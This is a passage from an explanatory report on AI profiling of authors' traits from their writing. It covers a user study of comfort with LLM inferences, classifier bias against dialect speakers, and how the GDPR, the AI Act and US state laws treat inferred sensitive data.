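The best recent evidence on attitudes comes from Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* They recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, aged 18 to 54, and used software to analyse each person's exported chat history. The software extracted facts from the user's messages, then inferred things the user had not stated. For example, a request for help with a sick-leave email, together with an offer to finish some work that night, might suggest that the user feels pressure to work while ill.

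Each participant rated 12 inferences, two from each of six categories such as identity, interests and relationships. In each category, the participant picked one inference that stood out, and the software added the one it rated most sensitive among the rest. One participant rated only 11, so there were 215 in total.

The 18 people were comfortable with the inferences on average, rating their comfort 3.97 on a five-point scale, and reported more curiosity than distress. But 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.17 for the 12 they found intrusive but unsurprising. When an inference was surprising, people objected more to how the system could have made it than to the information itself.

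Both accurate and inaccurate inferences made participants uncomfortable. Participants considered 166 of the inferences accurate and were uncomfortable with 15 of them (9%). They considered about 34 inaccurate and were uncomfortable with 22 (about two thirds). In one case the software mistook a detail in a job advert the user had pasted for a fact about the user. Accurate inferences that caused discomfort included one linked to a participant's gender identity and others about unpublished research.

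Comfort also depended on who would use the inference, as the average ratings show:

| Who would use it, and for what | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to target adverts | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the platform and got something in return. This suggests people would be less comfortable with a stranger profiling their public posts, since neither would be true, but the study didn't test this. The sample was also small, at 18 people, and most of them used AI every day. Anyone who strongly objects to being profiled would probably not have uploaded their chat history.

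Monteiro and colleagues recommend letting users see the messages behind each inference, correct the inference if it is wrong, restrict who may use it, and have it expire. All of this requires the profiler to tell the user that the inference exists.

### Unequal error

Classifiers tend to mislabel the same people repeatedly, because someone who writes unlike most of their group will get the same wrong label from every system that learned the same patterns.

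An overall accuracy figure can hide the problem. Suppose that a platform has 10,000 adult users, of whom 1,000 write in a minority dialect. Its software mistakes 4% of the other adults for minors, but 12% of the dialect speakers:

| Group | Adults | Wrongly flagged as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect speakers | 1,000 | 120 (12%) |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 360 (4%) |
| All adults | 10,000 | 480 (4.8%) |

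The company can truthfully report an error rate of 4.8% even though a tenth of its users make up a quarter of the adults who have to send a selfie or a passport to get their accounts back.

The numbers in the table are invented, but studies have measured similar gaps in related tasks. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that classifiers trained on standard datasets labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked for judgements about the writers. The models gave the dialect's speakers less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. Neither study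 measured errors in guessing age or gender, so the size of the gap there is unknown.

To find such a gap, a company must know which users speak the dialect, and that may reveal their ethnic origin. A company that refuses to collect sensitive data therefore can't easily check whether its software is fair. It could ask a sample of volunteers for the information, though they may differ from other users.

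More training data can narrow the gap for dialect speakers, but it can't help non-binary users if the software offers only "male" and "female". Adding a "non-binary" label would expose people who have not told anyone they are non-binary, and the software would also wrongly apply it to men and women who write unusually. Asking users their gender, or doing without the information, avoids both harms.

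### What EU data protection law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* quote the definition in full. Its examples include health, interests, behaviour and location, but these are only illustrative, so estimating a user's age or gender from posts counts too. A general description of how teenagers write isn't profiling, but the European Commission notes that applying a group profile to a particular person is.

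Profiling is not illegal in itself, but the profiler needs one of the legal grounds in the regulation, such as consent, a legal duty or a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's, and must use no more data than the purpose requires. Public posts are still personal data, so using them also requires a legal ground. In the Lithuanian judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a public body's lack of staff can't justify interfering with fundamental rights.

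Stricter rules apply to a list of sensitive traits in Article 9. Processing data that reveal them is prohibited unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Most of the traits that author profilers infer are not on the list:

| Inferred trait | Sensitive under Article 9? |
|---|---|
| Age, gender, town, occupation | Not in themselves |
| Native language, place of birth | Arguably, where they reveal ethnic origin |
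| Political opinions, religion, trade union membership | Yes |
| Health, including pregnancy | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes |

Users also have the right to see the data held about them, to have errors corrected and to object to the data's use. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made by software alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. A separate directive covers the police and forbids profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive traits.

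### The 2022 ruling on indirectly revealed data

In the Lithuanian case, the Court of Justice had to decide whether a partner's name counts as sensitive data when nobody has stated anyone's sexual orientation. Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions or religion but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" could imply a more direct link. The judges rejected that distinction, partly because the regulation defines health data as data that "reveal" something about a person's health. They also reasoned that a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of giving sensitive data extra protection. Data that reveal sexual orientation indirectly, through comparison or deduction, are therefore sensitive.

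Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* calls this a very broad interpretation. The judgment doesn't specify how reliable the deduction has to be. A partner's name makes the deduction nearly certain, whereas a language model's guess at someone's politics from comments about films is only probable. If any clue were enough, almost every post would be sensitive data, and a forum that only hosts posts would need a legal exception to host them. The case is much stronger against a company that runs software to infer the trait.

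Two later rulings in cases about Meta strengthen the protection. In 2023 the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so profilers can't avoid it by arguing that their guesses are often wrong. Article 9 also has an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public". In 2024 the Court ruled that a man who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event had not allowed Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation for advertising. The exception may cover a public post that says "I'm gay", but it seems unlikely to cover a guess based on the same person's other posts.

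An early draft of the European Commission's 2025 GDPR amendments would have removed much of the ruling's effect by limiting sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" a trait. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, this would have ended protection for anything derived by profiling, such as a pattern of visits to a health clinic. *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (Newman, 2025) reports that the Commission removed the change before publishing its proposal.

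Other parts of the proposal remain in dispute. The campaign group EDRi (2026) argues that new exceptions would let sensitive data stay in AI systems where removing it would take disproportionate effort, which would also weaken protection for inferred traits. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, and White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the current definition of personal data. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the 2022 ruling stands until a new law passes.

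### Whether the AI Act's bans reach text

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that sorts individuals by biometric (bodily or behavioural) data to infer their race, politics, religion, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. It has also banned AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime.

The first ban doesn't cover the wording of posts. The European Commission's guidelines treat written text as non-biometric and exclude social media activity from biometric categorisation, although how a person types is biometric. The ban therefore prohibits software from inferring a user's politics from the face in a profile picture but not from the caption, which falls under the GDPR.

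The Commission's guidelines tie behavioural biometrics to movements and motor skills, which would leave grammar out. Some researchers would include it, since *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* treats a person's grammar as a behavioural trait much like their gait. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes on its page *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding, so a court could disagree with them.

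The second ban has no such limit on the kind of data, so it can reach text.

| Use | Covered by a ban? |
|---|---|
| Inferring politics from the words of posts | No, because text is not biometric |
| Inferring politics from faces in posted photos | Yes |
| Estimating age from faces in posted photos | No, because age is not a listed trait |
| Scoring users' risk of terrorism solely from traits inferred from their posts | Yes |
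| Profiling the unknown writer of a ransom note | Probably not, because the crime has already happened |
| Helping officers assess a suspect when verifiable facts already link the person to a crime | No, though strict rules may apply |

The word "solely" matters most in the second ban. For example, the Commission would expect it to be illegal for police to predict terrorism using only people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Adding another factor takes a system outside the ban only if that factor is real and substantial. An officer's approval of the score doesn't meet the explicit exemption, because the officer's assessment must already rest on facts linked to a crime.

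A detector that flags adults who pose as children is harder to classify. Police have a fact to start from if a child has reported the account, but only a profile if they scan every account and treat an adult writing style as a sign of a future offence. A platform that runs the same scan to protect its users is probably outside the ban, since the Commission excludes companies that profile customers in the ordinary course of business without trying to predict a particular crime.

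### Inferred traits in US state law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. California's privacy act, which applies to businesses above a certain size, lists inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose such inferences to a consumer who asks, even if it drew them from public information. The business doesn't have to reveal its method of inference if that is a trade secret.

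California also lets people limit the use of their sensitive information, except when a business processes it without the purpose of inferring characteristics about them. The right may therefore apply to a shop that uses an order for a religious book to infer the customer's religion, but not to one that only stores the order.

Colorado's rules, adopted in 2023, go further on sensitive inferences, including those about health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. A company normally needs consent to make them. It can make them without consent for people over 13 only if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and the company deletes the inferences within 24 hours, shares them with nobody and uses them for no other purpose.

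Most other state privacy laws, such as Virginia's, require consent for data "revealing" a sensitive trait and let people opt out of profiling used in important decisions, such as those about loans or jobs. Minnesota lets people question the result of such profiling and learn the reasons for it. These laws usually don't count public information as personal data, and public information can include posts that a user has made available to everyone. A company could therefore argue that they don't cover a profile built from public posts. They also offer little protection against the government, because they regulate businesses.

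### Permit it or prohibit it

People who defend profiling usually have a particular use in mind. In child protection, software that spots adults posing as children better than the Isis pupils did could prevent serious harm. People might avoid sending money to a fraudster if they knew that the person's writing didn't match their claimed persona. Health researchers need the overall age and sex breakdown of the people whose posts they study, but not any individual's age or sex.

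The health researchers have the easiest case to defend, because a count can be right even when many individual guesses are wrong. Suppose that software identifies 80% of the women in a test sample as women, and wrongly labels 10% of the men as women. If it labels 45% of a new group as women, the true share is

(0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.50

The researchers can publish the 50% and delete the individual labels. The correction works only if the test's error rates also hold for the new group.

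Child protection and fraud prevention need stricter conditions because they involve judging a particular account. A result should only prompt further checks. For the crime-prediction systems that the AI Act allows, the Commission expects trained reviewers who understand a system's limits, know that people tend to trust software too much, and have the authority to stop the system. Reuse should also be banned. One more word in a prompt is enough to request a user's religion as well as their age, so permission to infer age should not cover religion.

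The case for prohibition starts with the AI Act, which bans inferring religion from a face because the result can lead to discrimination without the person's knowledge. Inferring religion from a caption carries the same risk. A ban would also be simpler to apply than the GDPR's exceptions, which mostly depend on someone discovering the profile and complaining. Even so, data protection authorities that wanted a wider ban have focused on bodily signals. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that in 2021 they called for a general ban on automated recognition of faces, voices, gait and similar signals in public places.

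A ban on inferring sensitive traits from text would be hard to write. Any language model that answers a question about someone's pregnancy has inferred something about their health, so the ban would cover ordinary conversation. A ban on storing such inferences, or on using them in decisions about the person, would avoid that problem and is close to what Colorado already requires. It would work best against companies and public bodies, which keep records that a regulator can inspect.

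It would do much less against a jealous former partner, because profiling one person costs almost nothing and the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities. AI companies could train their models to refuse requests to profile people, but a model may not be able to tell a stalker from a researcher or a worried parent, since all three can paste in the same posts and ask the same question.
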